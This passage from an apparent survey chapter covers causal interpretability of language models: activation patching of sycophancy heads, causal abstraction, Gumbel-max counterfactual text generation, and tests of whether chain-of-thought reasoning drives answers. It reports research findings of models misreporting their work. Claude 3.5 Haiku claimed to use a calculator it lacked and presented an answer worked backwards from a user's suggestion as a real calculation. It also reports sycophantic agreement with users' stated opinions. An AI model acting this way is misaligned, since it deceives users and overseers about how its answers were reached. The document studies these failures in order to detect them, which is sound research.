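Here D is the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the suggested one. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully undid the effect of the opinion. Recovery began to rise around layer 12.

A patching effect alone might only reveal where the model selects an answer. Chen and colleagues therefore created a control without an opinion, swapping the letters of the right option and a wrong one, which changed both the correct letter and the model's answer. In this control, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. The effect in those earlier layers therefore seems specific to the opinion, which influences the model several layers before it selects an answer.

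Switching off a small set of early attention heads removed most of the agreement with users and hardly affected accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In two other models, the signal was spread over more heads. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads was responsible.

It is less clear that such heads affect only sycophantic agreement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that an intervention that reduced such agreement also weakened the effect of corrections from reliable sources. Chen and colleagues used a different intervention, so changing the heads they found may not have this side effect. If it did, though, measuring accuracy on questions in which the user states no opinion would not reveal it.

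### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a whole proposed algorithm, whereas patching one activation tests a single step. Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The analyst writes the algorithm as a small SCM without noise, called the high-level causal model, and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on the algorithm has the same result as the matching intervention on the network.

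Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, and an analyst thinks it works like this:

- S = a + b
- Total = S + c

It might instead add b and c first, or add all three at once. The totals would be the same, so testing its accuracy cannot settle the matter. The analyst suspects that certain activations hold a + b, and tests this with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on the base input 2, 3, 4. The total is 9.
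2. Run it on the source input 7, 1, 5, and save the suspected activations.
3. Run the base input again, with the saved activations in place of its own.

The algorithm predicts 8 + 4 = 12. Other possibilities predict other totals:

| What the patched activations hold | New total |
|---|---|
| a + b | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| a alone | 7 + 3 + 4 = 14 |
| b + c | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| The finished total | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

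The inputs should be chosen so that different hypotheses predict different totals. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, swapping in the source's activations would give 12 whether they hold a + b or b + c. It also helps to try a source with the same a + b as the base, such as 4, 1, 9 for a base of 2, 3, 4. The total should then stay at 9 if the activations hold a + b, but it would be 11 if they held a alone.

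Each prediction is a counterfactual about a particular run, which the analyst can check directly. No one can try every input, so the usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps for which the algorithm and the network have the same output.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger and colleagues therefore look for a rotation of the activations that gathers the variable into a few coordinates, and swap only those. The rotation is an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. A program adjusts the rotation until the swaps give the predicted outputs.

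### How a patch can mislead

After the patch in the example, some of the network's activations correspond to a + b = 8 while others still come from 2 and 3. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the output might only reflect a disrupted network. But a disrupted network would be unlikely to give the exact predicted total repeatedly, so repeated matches are good evidence against this explanation when many outputs are possible, though weak evidence when there are only two.

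In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five small models on two-option questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations. This reversed more than half of the answers, but a model reduced to guessing would also reverse about half.

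They therefore also steered in random directions of the same size, perpendicular to the probe's direction. The share of reversed answers generally levelled off around 50%, and strong steering produced more replies without a readable answer. The probe's direction still reversed more answers than the random directions for every model and task, so confusion alone cannot explain the reversals.

However, the steering acted on every token that the model wrote, so it establishes only that the direction matters during the reasoning. Cox and colleagues suggest that the model's answer was settled before the reasoning began. Patching only the activations from before the reasoning would test this more directly.

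A patch can also work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for patches that change only some directions in the activations. Suppose an output copies the second of two neurons. The first neuron is 1 for plural words and 0 for singular words, while the second is always 0, so the output is always 0. Patching only the component along the direction (1, 1) from a plural word's activations, (1, 0), into a singular word's activations, (0, 0), gives (½, ½) and raises the output to ½.

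The patch combines a neuron that carries the information but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but normally never changes. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the network uses the diagonal to pass on whether a word is plural. Makelov and colleagues argue that such patches need additional evidence, though they don't reject them. Here, swapping both neurons completely is enough to reveal the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0.

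An intervention can also miss a real effect. Suppose two heads can both pass on a user's opinion, but the second does so only when the first is switched off. Switching off the first then changes nothing, although the model was using it. This is one possible reason why the X-ray model's predictions survived the loss of several suspect heads. Switching off both heads would reveal the effect. Changing the opinion that the first head passes on might also reveal it, because the first head would still be active and the second would not take over.

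If backup heads were hiding effects, changing all the heads together should have a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. Vig and colleagues found that the two differed by at most 11.3%, so backup heads probably hid little in that case. We can't infer from this how much they hide in other models or behaviors.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to alignment maps. It proves that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, instead of a rotation, then any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof relies on a few further assumptions, mainly that different inputs always lead to different activations and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any given output.

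The adding network shows roughly why. If every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can recover all three numbers from them. It can then calculate that the patched total should be 12 and produce activations that make the network output 12. The same method would work for an algorithm that adds b and c first. Because the map has done the arithmetic, the successful swap provides no evidence of how the network does it.

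The theorem assumes a network that can already do the task, but Sutter and colleagues ran experiments on untrained language models with random weights. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who isn't giving. With a flexible map, the interchange intervention accuracy for the untrained models was 100%.

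One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Their accuracy followed the model's progress during training more closely, though it was sometimes higher than the model's own. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always. Using only linear maps may therefore miss a real variable, though allowing any map can lead an analyst to find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes.

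A more promising reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. The flexible map did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data, whereas a map that had found the model's own variable should work for any name. An ordinary held-out test set is not enough, because the flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names.

The objection also doesn't apply to patches that move whole activations without a learned map, like those Chen and colleagues used, because there is no map that could perform the computation instead of the model.

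### Calculating or working backwards

When a model's written reasoning arrives at an answer the user suggested, the model may have calculated the answer or started from the suggestion. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports examples of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model.

To study Claude, researchers trained a replacement model that approximates it but is easier to interpret. The replacement has 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to the output. Because the replacement is imperfect, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on Claude itself.

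The trace for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route. Suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones made Claude answer "Sacramento". This is the same test as patching a + b, with the state as the intermediate result.

They then compared three arithmetic problems:

- Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64. The trace showed it calculating the square root of 64.
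- Claude had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it could not do directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The trace contained no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing.
- The problem involved the same cosine, which Claude then had to multiply by 5, but the user claimed to have got 4 as the final answer. The trace ran from the 4 and the 5 to 0.8. Claude had divided the suggested answer by 5 and presented the result as the cosine.

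Lindsey and colleagues found that suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Claude's response away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude's written reasoning in the cosine problem changed to reach the new suggestion, but in the square root problem Claude still got the right answer. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755. Since 0.8 is fairly close to that, checking its accuracy would not have shown how Claude arrived at it.

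Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which may well put the model in a state it never normally enters. Changing the suggested answer avoids that problem, and the two tests agree, which is convincing evidence that Claude worked backwards from the suggested answer in this case.

These interventions don't establish how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from tracing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they analyzed these problems with a clear idea of what they might find. The method also doesn't explain why Claude attended to the suggestion. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies the same kind of tracing to individual sentences of reasoning, which could make it easier to study many more cases.

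Probes already work on a larger scale. Mirtaheri and Belkin took cases where a model had given the hinted answer and trained probes to predict whether it would have answered differently without the hint. They labeled the cases by running each question with and without the hint. A probe on the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the full written reasoning. Such a probe could be useful for flagging answers that may depend on a hint, but because it only reads the activations, it doesn't identify what caused the answer.

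In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) intervened on a larger scale, but on ethical judgments instead of calculations. Two small models read personal stories and decided whether the author was in the wrong. Adding "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think" lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. A search of 500 responses from each model found that only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek acknowledged the suggestion.

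Sampled responses vary so much that comparing two of them is hard. Im and colleagues therefore kept one response fixed, ran the model over it with and without the suggestion in the prompt, and compared the probabilities for every next token. Then they patched activations from one run into the other. The most influential positions were mostly in the wording of the question itself and at "filler" tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. (By contrast, Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, patches the written reasoning steps.)

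Patching the question and the filler tokens together closed 16.2% of the gap between the two runs for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Im and colleagues call this a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. It was well above the result of patching the same number of random positions, but it leaves more than 80% of the gap unexplained. Because the response was kept fixed, these figures also exclude any influence the suggestion has by changing what the model writes and, in turn, the text that follows.

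## What would a language model have written if something had been different?

To measure how a suggestion changes what a model writes, we have the model write again without the suggestion, but even two responses to the same prompt usually differ.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that names blue as its favorite color and adds that blue is the color of the sea. What would it have added if it had picked purple? The simplest experiment is to change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue. The model might then thank the user for asking, but it might also have done so on a second run with "blue", so the new ending doesn't show the effect of changing the color.

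Such a run is a sample from the model's distribution under an intervention. A counterfactual about this particular reply must also reuse the random draws that produced it. With the same draws, the model in the example keeps the form of its original reply and writes that purple is the color of lavender.

Reusing the random seed is not enough to determine what the model would have written. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the original run used the first number to choose the first token of the reply. A model continuing after "purple" would use that number to choose its next token instead. Even if each position in the reply gets the same number as in the original run, the result depends on the rule that turns a random number into a token.

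### The Gumbel-max construction

For each token v in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score s_v. The token's probability is e^(s_v) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(s_j) over all tokens j. The Gumbel-max trick samples from these probabilities by adding noise to every score and taking the largest total:

next token = the v with the largest s_v + G_v

Each G_v is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). A program can produce one by computing −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

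To see why this gives the right probabilities, suppose token k's total is x. The density of that event is e^(s_k − x) × exp(−e^(s_k − x)), and each other token j has a total below x with probability exp(−e^(s_j − x)). Multiplying these together and integrating over x gives

P(k wins) = ∫ e^(s_k − x) exp(−Z e^(−x)) dx = e^(s_k) / Z

The model therefore generates text with the same probabilities as it would with any other correct sampler. But all the randomness is now in the G's and everything else is deterministic, which makes the whole process a structural causal model.

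Chatzi and colleagues build the sampler this way and store the state of the random number generator at each token, so they never have to infer the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, handle text whose noise nobody recorded. For each token in the text, their procedure is:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Z.
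2. Draw every other token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's score, allowing only values below the winning total.
3. Subtract the scores from the totals, which leaves the noise.

Many sets of noise values could have produced the same text, so the procedure samples one of them. The analyst then changes the prompt, an earlier token or the model itself (for example, by activation patching) and generates a new text with the same noise. If the new text is longer than the original, the procedure samples new noise for the extra tokens.

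### One answer with and without a cue

Suppose a multiple-choice question contains a cue pointing to option A. With the cue, the model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Without it, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. In one run with the cue, the model answered A. Would it still have answered A in that run if the cue had been removed?

A fresh run without the cue gives A with probability 0.3. With Gumbel-max, A wins when G_A − G_B is above a threshold, which is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 with the cue and log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 without it. The difference between two Gumbel draws exceeds t with probability 1 / (1 + e^t), which is 0.6 with the cue and 0.3 without it. Any difference above 0.85 is also above −0.41, so half of the runs that gave A with the cue (0.3/0.6 = 0.5) would still give A without it.

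Other answers are possible too. The table pairs 100 runs with the cue with what each would have been without it:

| How the runs pair up | A both times | A becomes B | B becomes A | B both times | Chance that an A survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Independent draws | 18 | 42 | 12 | 28 | 0.3 |
| As little overlap as possible | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

Every row has 60 A's with the cue and 30 without, so we can't distinguish the rows by observation or intervention, just as we couldn't distinguish the two equations for Y in the earlier example. Mixtures of the rows can produce any value from 0 to 0.5.

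This matters less for finding shortcuts. The cue raises the rate of A by 30 percentage points in every row, so fresh runs are enough to show that the model uses it. They also show that at least half of the A answers depended on the cue, but no number of runs can determine whether it was half or all of them.

### Counterfactual stability

The Gumbel-max model comes from research on evaluating decisions. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, defend it with a property they call counterfactual stability, which means that an outcome i can turn into another outcome j only if the change multiplies j's probability by more than it multiplies i's.

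The proof is short. Write p for the probabilities before the change and q for those afterwards. If i won before and j wins afterwards, then

log p_i + G_i > log p_j + G_j and log q_j + G_j > log q_i + G_i

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves q_j/p_j > q_i/p_i.

Removing the cue multiplies A's probability by 0.5 and B's by 1.75, so a run that gave B can't switch to A. The 30 runs that give A without the cue must therefore all be among the 60 that gave A with it. This gives 30/60 = 0.5, the same result as before, without using Gumbel noise.

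Stability rules out some strange behavior. With an ordinary sampler, the answer can depend on how the vocabulary is numbered, which it shouldn't. The sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. Suppose the model originally chose B, and a change moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the segments are in the order A, B, C, the random number was between 0.4 and 0.7. That whole range belongs to C after the change, so B always becomes C. If the order is B, A, C, the random number was below 0.3, and B always stays.

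Gumbel-max does not depend on the order. It keeps B 77% of the time and switches to C otherwise. But B was exactly as likely after the change as before, so one might expect it to stay every time. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, give the formula behind the 77%. The chance that outcome i wins both times is

1 / (1 + Σ_(j≠i) max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i))

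For B this is 1 / (1 + 4/3 + 2) = 0.23, and dividing by B's original probability of 0.3 gives 0.77. They prove that, with three outcomes, no single rule can preserve as much as possible for every pair of distributions. They instead train a rule for a particular purpose, such as estimating a treatment's effect with as little random error as possible.

Ravfogel and colleagues offer another argument for Gumbel noise. In a model of human judgment that Thurstone proposed in 1927, a person chooses by adding independent noise from the same distribution to each option's fixed score and taking the largest total. If a language model's choices work this way and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the model's probabilities. This doesn't explain why anyone should describe a language model this way, and they say they are relying on precedent. If a developer builds a sampler that does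 work this way, the counterfactual is a fact about that program, but another sampler with the same probabilities would have given a different counterfactual.

### Measuring what an edit disturbs

Replay can test whether a change to a model alters text that should stay the same. Two ordinary runs would differ even without a change to the model, because each uses new random noise. Replay reuses the noise inferred from the original text, so an unchanged model reproduces that text exactly, and every difference comes from the change.

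Ravfogel and colleagues gave GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, both small models, the first five words of Wikipedia sentences and let them write up to 25 more tokens. They then replayed the noise on altered versions of the models, with 500 sentences for each alteration:

- Knowledge editing used a method called MEMIT, which adjusts a few of the weights to change a single fact. One edit moved the Louvre to Rome and another moved koalas to New Zealand.
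- Steering altered the activations to make the model more honest, or to make its representations of men's biographies resemble those of women's.
- Instruction tuning replaced Llama with the version trained to follow instructions.

Knowledge editing was the most precise, but the original and replayed texts still had an edit distance of 10–15% (the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length). For each of the two MEMIT edits, four of the five sample pairs printed are identical and one differs substantially, so the figure probably reflects large changes to a few sentences. The koala edit, for example, changed a moth's native country from Mexico to Switzerland. Gender steering changed an assistant professor's department from education to microbiology.

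They also replayed 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model moved it to Rome in only 54.6% of them and left it in Paris in the rest. The edit also changed other details. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

That last change may not be a side effect, since a museum in Rome would plausibly have had a different founder. A slight shift in probabilities may also produce a large edit distance, because one different token near the start can change the rest of a sentence. Instruction tuning is meant to change how a model writes, so it is hard to say how much of its effect is unwanted. The change to the moth is better evidence of a side effect, because nothing about koalas should have caused it.

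### Comparing runs that share their noise

Chatzi and colleagues changed the text instead of the model. They took two 8-billion-parameter models' answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one token in each answer, and had the models rewrite everything after it. The rewritten text was closer to the original when the models reused the original noise than when they used fresh noise, as expected from stability. This held for both models and across the sampling settings the researchers tried, including two common ones that exclude unlikely tokens, for which stability isn't guaranteed.

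The texts still diverged, sometimes after a very small change. When the heroine of one story was renamed from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve, the replayed version matched the original for a while and then gave her a lost lover and a happy ending. Since the noise was the same, the new name must have shifted the probabilities enough to change the plot.

They also looked for bias by having Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records. Among the 114 people it made up, men and women had the same median income. But when they changed a person's sex and replayed the rest of the record, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. How many individual incomes changed depends on the Gumbel-max assumption, as with the A answers above. The average change doesn't depend on it, and they would also have found that change with enough fresh runs.

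Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that running different models with the same noise can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them reliably. Suppose one model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another 50%. With separate noise, the difference in their scores on a question has a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. With shared noise, at best, the models differ only on the 10% of questions that the better one alone gets right. The variance is then 0.09, so the same precision takes less than a fifth as many questions.

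Benz and colleagues also found that shared noise can change how models rank when judges compare their answers in pairs. In the invented example with separate noise, only the better model is right on 30% of questions, and only the weaker one is right on 20%. With shared noise, those figures fall to 10% and 0%. The better model's accuracy is 10 points higher in both cases, but its win rate, excluding ties, rises from 60% to 100%. Because win rates depend partly on whether the models share noise, anyone reporting one should say whether they did.

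### Is a fresh run enough?

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that to find out what a model might have written for another prompt, one should simply give it that prompt, without carrying over the noise from the original run. Everyone accepts this when a model always picks its most probable token, because there is no noise to carry over. Beckers extends it to models that sample.

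The argument depends on how we describe the sampling. In a deterministic causal model, hidden noise determines every outcome, and a counterfactual keeps that noise fixed. In a nondeterministic model, the outcome itself is random, so seeing which token followed one text gives us no information about what would have followed a different text. Every token a language model writes depends on the whole prompt, so if the prompt changes, the counterfactual distribution is the model's ordinary distribution for the new prompt, regardless of what it wrote originally.

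Beckers doubts that anyone asking about a different prompt cares about the hidden numbers computers use to sample. If a program takes its seed from the clock, the answer to a counterfactual that keeps the seed could depend on when the program ran. Gumbel-max avoids this only by replacing the sampler. Outsiders can't do that for most commercial models, but anyone with access to a model can run it again on the changed prompt.

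Beckers also regards stability as a bias towards the original text that is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. For example, someone explaining a loan refusal may want to find the smallest change to the application that would have led to a very different decision. A method that favors similar outputs makes such changes harder to find.

The main difficulty with this view concerns changes that have no effect. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and adding a space to the prompt leaves those probabilities unchanged. On Beckers's account, the number would almost certainly have been different with the space, whereas with Gumbel-max it would have been the same. The Gumbel-max answer seems much more natural if the question is what the space did. Beckers could reply that the space did nothing and the number would have differed only because it was drawn again.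 That is consistent, but it means that his counterfactuals cannot separate the effect of a change from the luck of a new run in a single case.

Beckers offers a way to add stability without Gumbel noise, which is to take the ordinary distribution for the new prompt, delete the outcomes that stability forbids, and rescale the rest. But the resulting totals can be wrong. In the cue example, an A would stay an A with probability 0.3, and a B would always stay a B. Over 100 runs, that makes 60 × 0.3 = 18 A's without the cue, but the model actually gives 30. Gumbel-max counterfactuals give the right total, as do Beckers's own without the stability restriction.

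The case for carrying noise over is strongest when some of it comes from outside the model. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026), a language model configures a simulated 5G network, and the operator wonders what would have happened with a different instruction. The users' positions and the traffic would have been the same, but a fresh run would change them. Farzaneh and colleagues recorded the language model's noise and trained a neural network to infer the conditions in the 5G network from how it had behaved. Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicted data rates was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run. The method made its predictions with the same software that simulated the 5G network, so a real network would probably be harder to predict.

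Beckers is right that a fresh run is enough to test whether a cue changes the distribution of answers, which is the most common question about shortcuts. Experiments that edit a reasoning step and resample what follows also use fresh runs. Replay is useful for tracing a change through one text and for reducing random error, as long as researchers don't treat the choice of noise as a finding about the model.

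In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) produce improved versions of students' writing that stay close to the originals. They infer random noise with which a language model could have written a student's text, multiply it by a number β, and reuse it when the model writes a version with a different grade. A larger β keeps the new text closer to the student's, and the choice of β is a matter of taste. On one set of summaries, the agreement between the intended grade and the one an automatic grader gave was 0.67 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.33 for the best of three other methods. But multiplying the noise changes the model's probabilities, so for most values of β the result is a useful revision but not a sample of what the model would have written.

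### When the tokens no longer line up

Token-by-token replay has a more practical weakness with long texts. It matches noise to positions, so the draw that helped choose the fortieth token of the original also helps choose the fortieth token of the new text. If the new text gains a word early, every later draw lines up with the wrong part of the text. The procedure carries over which tokens did well at which positions, but no information about the text as a whole, such as that it was a biography of a chemist.

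The same token can also mean different things in different contexts. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. Replay still favors the token "2", so it makes the agent more likely to act recklessly with the lion, even though it was cautious with the bear.

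Pona and colleagues carry over a description of the action instead of its tokens. The description, which they call an abstraction, might be "cautious" or "bold". Their method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the description of what the agent did.
2. Use that noise to find the description that would apply in the new situation.
3. Choose an action that fits the new description, in proportion to how likely the model is to take each one.

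Some invented probabilities show the difference:

| Option | Bear scene | Lion scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face it, 0.3 | Hide, 0.3 |
| 2 | Hide, 0.4 | Face it, 0.5 |
| 3 | Run, 0.3 | Run, 0.2 |

Only option 2 rises in probability, so stability ensures that token-level replay always keeps it, and the agent faces the lion every time. In a fresh run, the agent faces it half the time. At the level of descriptions, the probability of caution falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If that choice follows Gumbel-max, a cautious agent would stay cautious with probability 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. It would hide in 43% of cases, run in 29%, and face the lion in 29%.

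Pona and colleagues tested the method on longer texts by repeating the gender steering of GPT2-XL on 250 biographies, with the person's profession as the abstraction. The most probable profession differed from the original in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with token-level replay. They also changed the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments and tracked the emotion of the continuation. For GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with token-level replay. For a small Llama model, the figures were 5% and 37%.

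These comparisons favor the new method because it is designed to preserve what they measure. The gap was smaller when another language model chose the categories. In the Reddit test with Llama, the category changed in 41% of cases with the new method, compared with 67% with token-level replay.

The results cast doubt on how to interpret the earlier side effects. Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, have the same distribution as fresh runs, and this is also true of token-level counterfactuals. Both methods therefore produce the same overall mix of professions from the steered model and differ only in which new biography they pair with each original. Much of the 40% may come from that pairing rather than from the steering. Counting the professions in fresh runs with and without steering would show any overall shift, regardless of the pairing.

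The new method needs no access to a model's internals, but it needs many samples from the model, and someone has to choose the abstraction. A very broad abstraction, such as "cautious", treats hiding and running as interchangeable, while a very narrow one brings back the problem of matching exact words. Profession is a sensible choice for testing whether steering changes people's jobs, but it would not carry over their nationality or age, so an analyst interested in those would need to start again with a different abstraction.

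## Does the answer depend on the written reasoning or directly on the prompt?

A language model that reasons in writing could take its answer from the written steps, compute it directly from the question, or repeat an answer that the user suggested. Researchers test which of these happens by changing one part of the text, keeping the rest the same, and having the model answer again.

### Four possible graphs

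Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, divide the text into three variables. The instruction is the wording around the question, the reasoning is the chain of thought, and the answer is the final line. They then tested two possible arrows for each model and task:

- Reasoning → Answer. They kept the instruction and corrupted the reasoning, by replacing numbers with random ones in math problems or negating the last third of the statements in logic problems. For some tasks they also tried supplying correct reasoning.
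- Instruction → Answer. They kept the reasoning and changed the instruction, either by rewording it (asking the model to imagine it was a chef, for instance) or by adding a sentence that suggested a wrong answer.

They drew an arrow if accuracy changed significantly. They judged this with McNemar's test, which compares how many questions went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. The two arrows give four possible graphs:

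| Graph | Reasoning → Answer | Instruction → Answer | Proposed interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The reasoning explains an answer reached some other way |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| Isolation | No | No | The answer comes straight from the question, or from chance |

Bao and colleagues consider the causal chain ideal. In the common-cause graph, the instruction is a confounder of the reasoning and the answer.

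### Addition and word problems in GPT-3.5

Tests of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT, gave nearly opposite results on six-digit addition and on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems.

| What the model received | Addition | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning, original instruction | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Correct reasoning | 76.8% | 100% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 76.4% | 1.8% |
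| Reworded instruction | 53.2% | 74.2% |
| Instruction suggesting a wrong answer | 22.8% | 74.6% |

On addition problems, the quality of the reasoning hardly affected the answers, but a wrong suggestion in the prompt made most of them wrong even though the reasoning stayed the same. This pattern fits the common-cause graph, in which the prompt influences both the reasoning and the answer. GPT-3.5 did not need written reasoning for these sums, since it got 96.2% right when it answered directly. When it wrote out its steps, 64.8% of its responses combined wrong steps with a right answer.

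GPT-3.5's results on GSM8K fit the causal chain, because the model ignored the wrong suggestion and followed the reasoning almost completely, whether the reasoning was right or wrong. However, reasoning on these problems usually ends with the answer, so a model that copied the last number would produce the same pattern.

Across four models and six tasks, Bao and colleagues found 4 causal chains, 5 common causes, 10 full connections and 5 cases of isolation.

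### Adding the thinking stage

Many reasoning models write two texts before the answer: a long stretch of thinking, then a shorter set of reasoning steps for the reader. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, therefore added thinking as a fourth variable. They also changed how they measured effects. The average treatment effect is the change in accuracy that an intervention causes, but a fall from 90% to 0 and a fall from 70% to 0 are equally complete. The relative average treatment effect divides the fall by the largest one possible:

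relative effect = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Increases count as zero, because all the interventions in this study should do harm. The results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were as follows:

| What changed | Multiplication | Relative effect | Addition | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0% | – | 99.6% | – |
| Thinking | 98.8% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
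| Reasoning steps | 65.2% | 34.1% | 27.8% | 72.1% |
| Instruction | 98.2% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 1.8% |

For multiplication, the effect of the reasoning steps is (0.990 − 0.652) / 0.990 = 34.1%. This was the only significant effect, which makes this a causal chain. The 1.8% effect of a wrong suggestion was also significant, so Fu and colleagues classify that task as a full connection.

The 0.2% for thinking measures only its direct effect on the answer, because the experiment kept intact the reasoning steps that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after the thinking. Thinking could still determine the answer by shaping those steps, which would make the steps a mediator.

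Fu and colleagues classified five ordinary language models and five reasoning models on six tasks each. The ordinary models had the ideal causal chain in 30% of cases and the reasoning models in 63%. Three of the reasoning models were distilled, meaning they had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, and each had the ideal chain on 50% of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each had it on 83%. RLVR rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct.

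Each model was tested on six tasks, so 50% means three tasks and 83% means five. Four of the five ordinary models also date from 2023, so comparing 30% with 63% partly compares older models with newer ones. The fifth, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had an ideal chain in 50% of cases, the same as the distilled models. Writing out long reasoning therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce causal chains.

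### What a missing arrow means

A significance test can fail to detect an effect that exists. DeepSeek-R1's score on 500 additions fell from 498 to 489 when the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and that was enough for an arrow. GPT-4's score on FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems, fell from 140 to 130 when Fu and colleagues corrupted its reasoning, but this larger drop produced no arrow. If only ten answers had changed, all from right to wrong, McNemar's test would have found the drop significant (p = 0.002). Some answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, which made the drop look more like chance, even though the reasoning may well have affected those answers too.

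The classification also depends on which interventions are counted. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, corrupted reasoning lowered accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.2%, but correct reasoning raised it to 100%. Bao and colleagues counted both experiments and found a causal chain. Fu and colleagues counted only the first and found isolation, which they interpret as answering from memory. That is hard to believe, because GPT-4 got only 49.6% of these problems right when it answered without reasoning. More likely, GPT-4 used the correct reasoning and worked around the wrong numbers in the corrupted reasoning.

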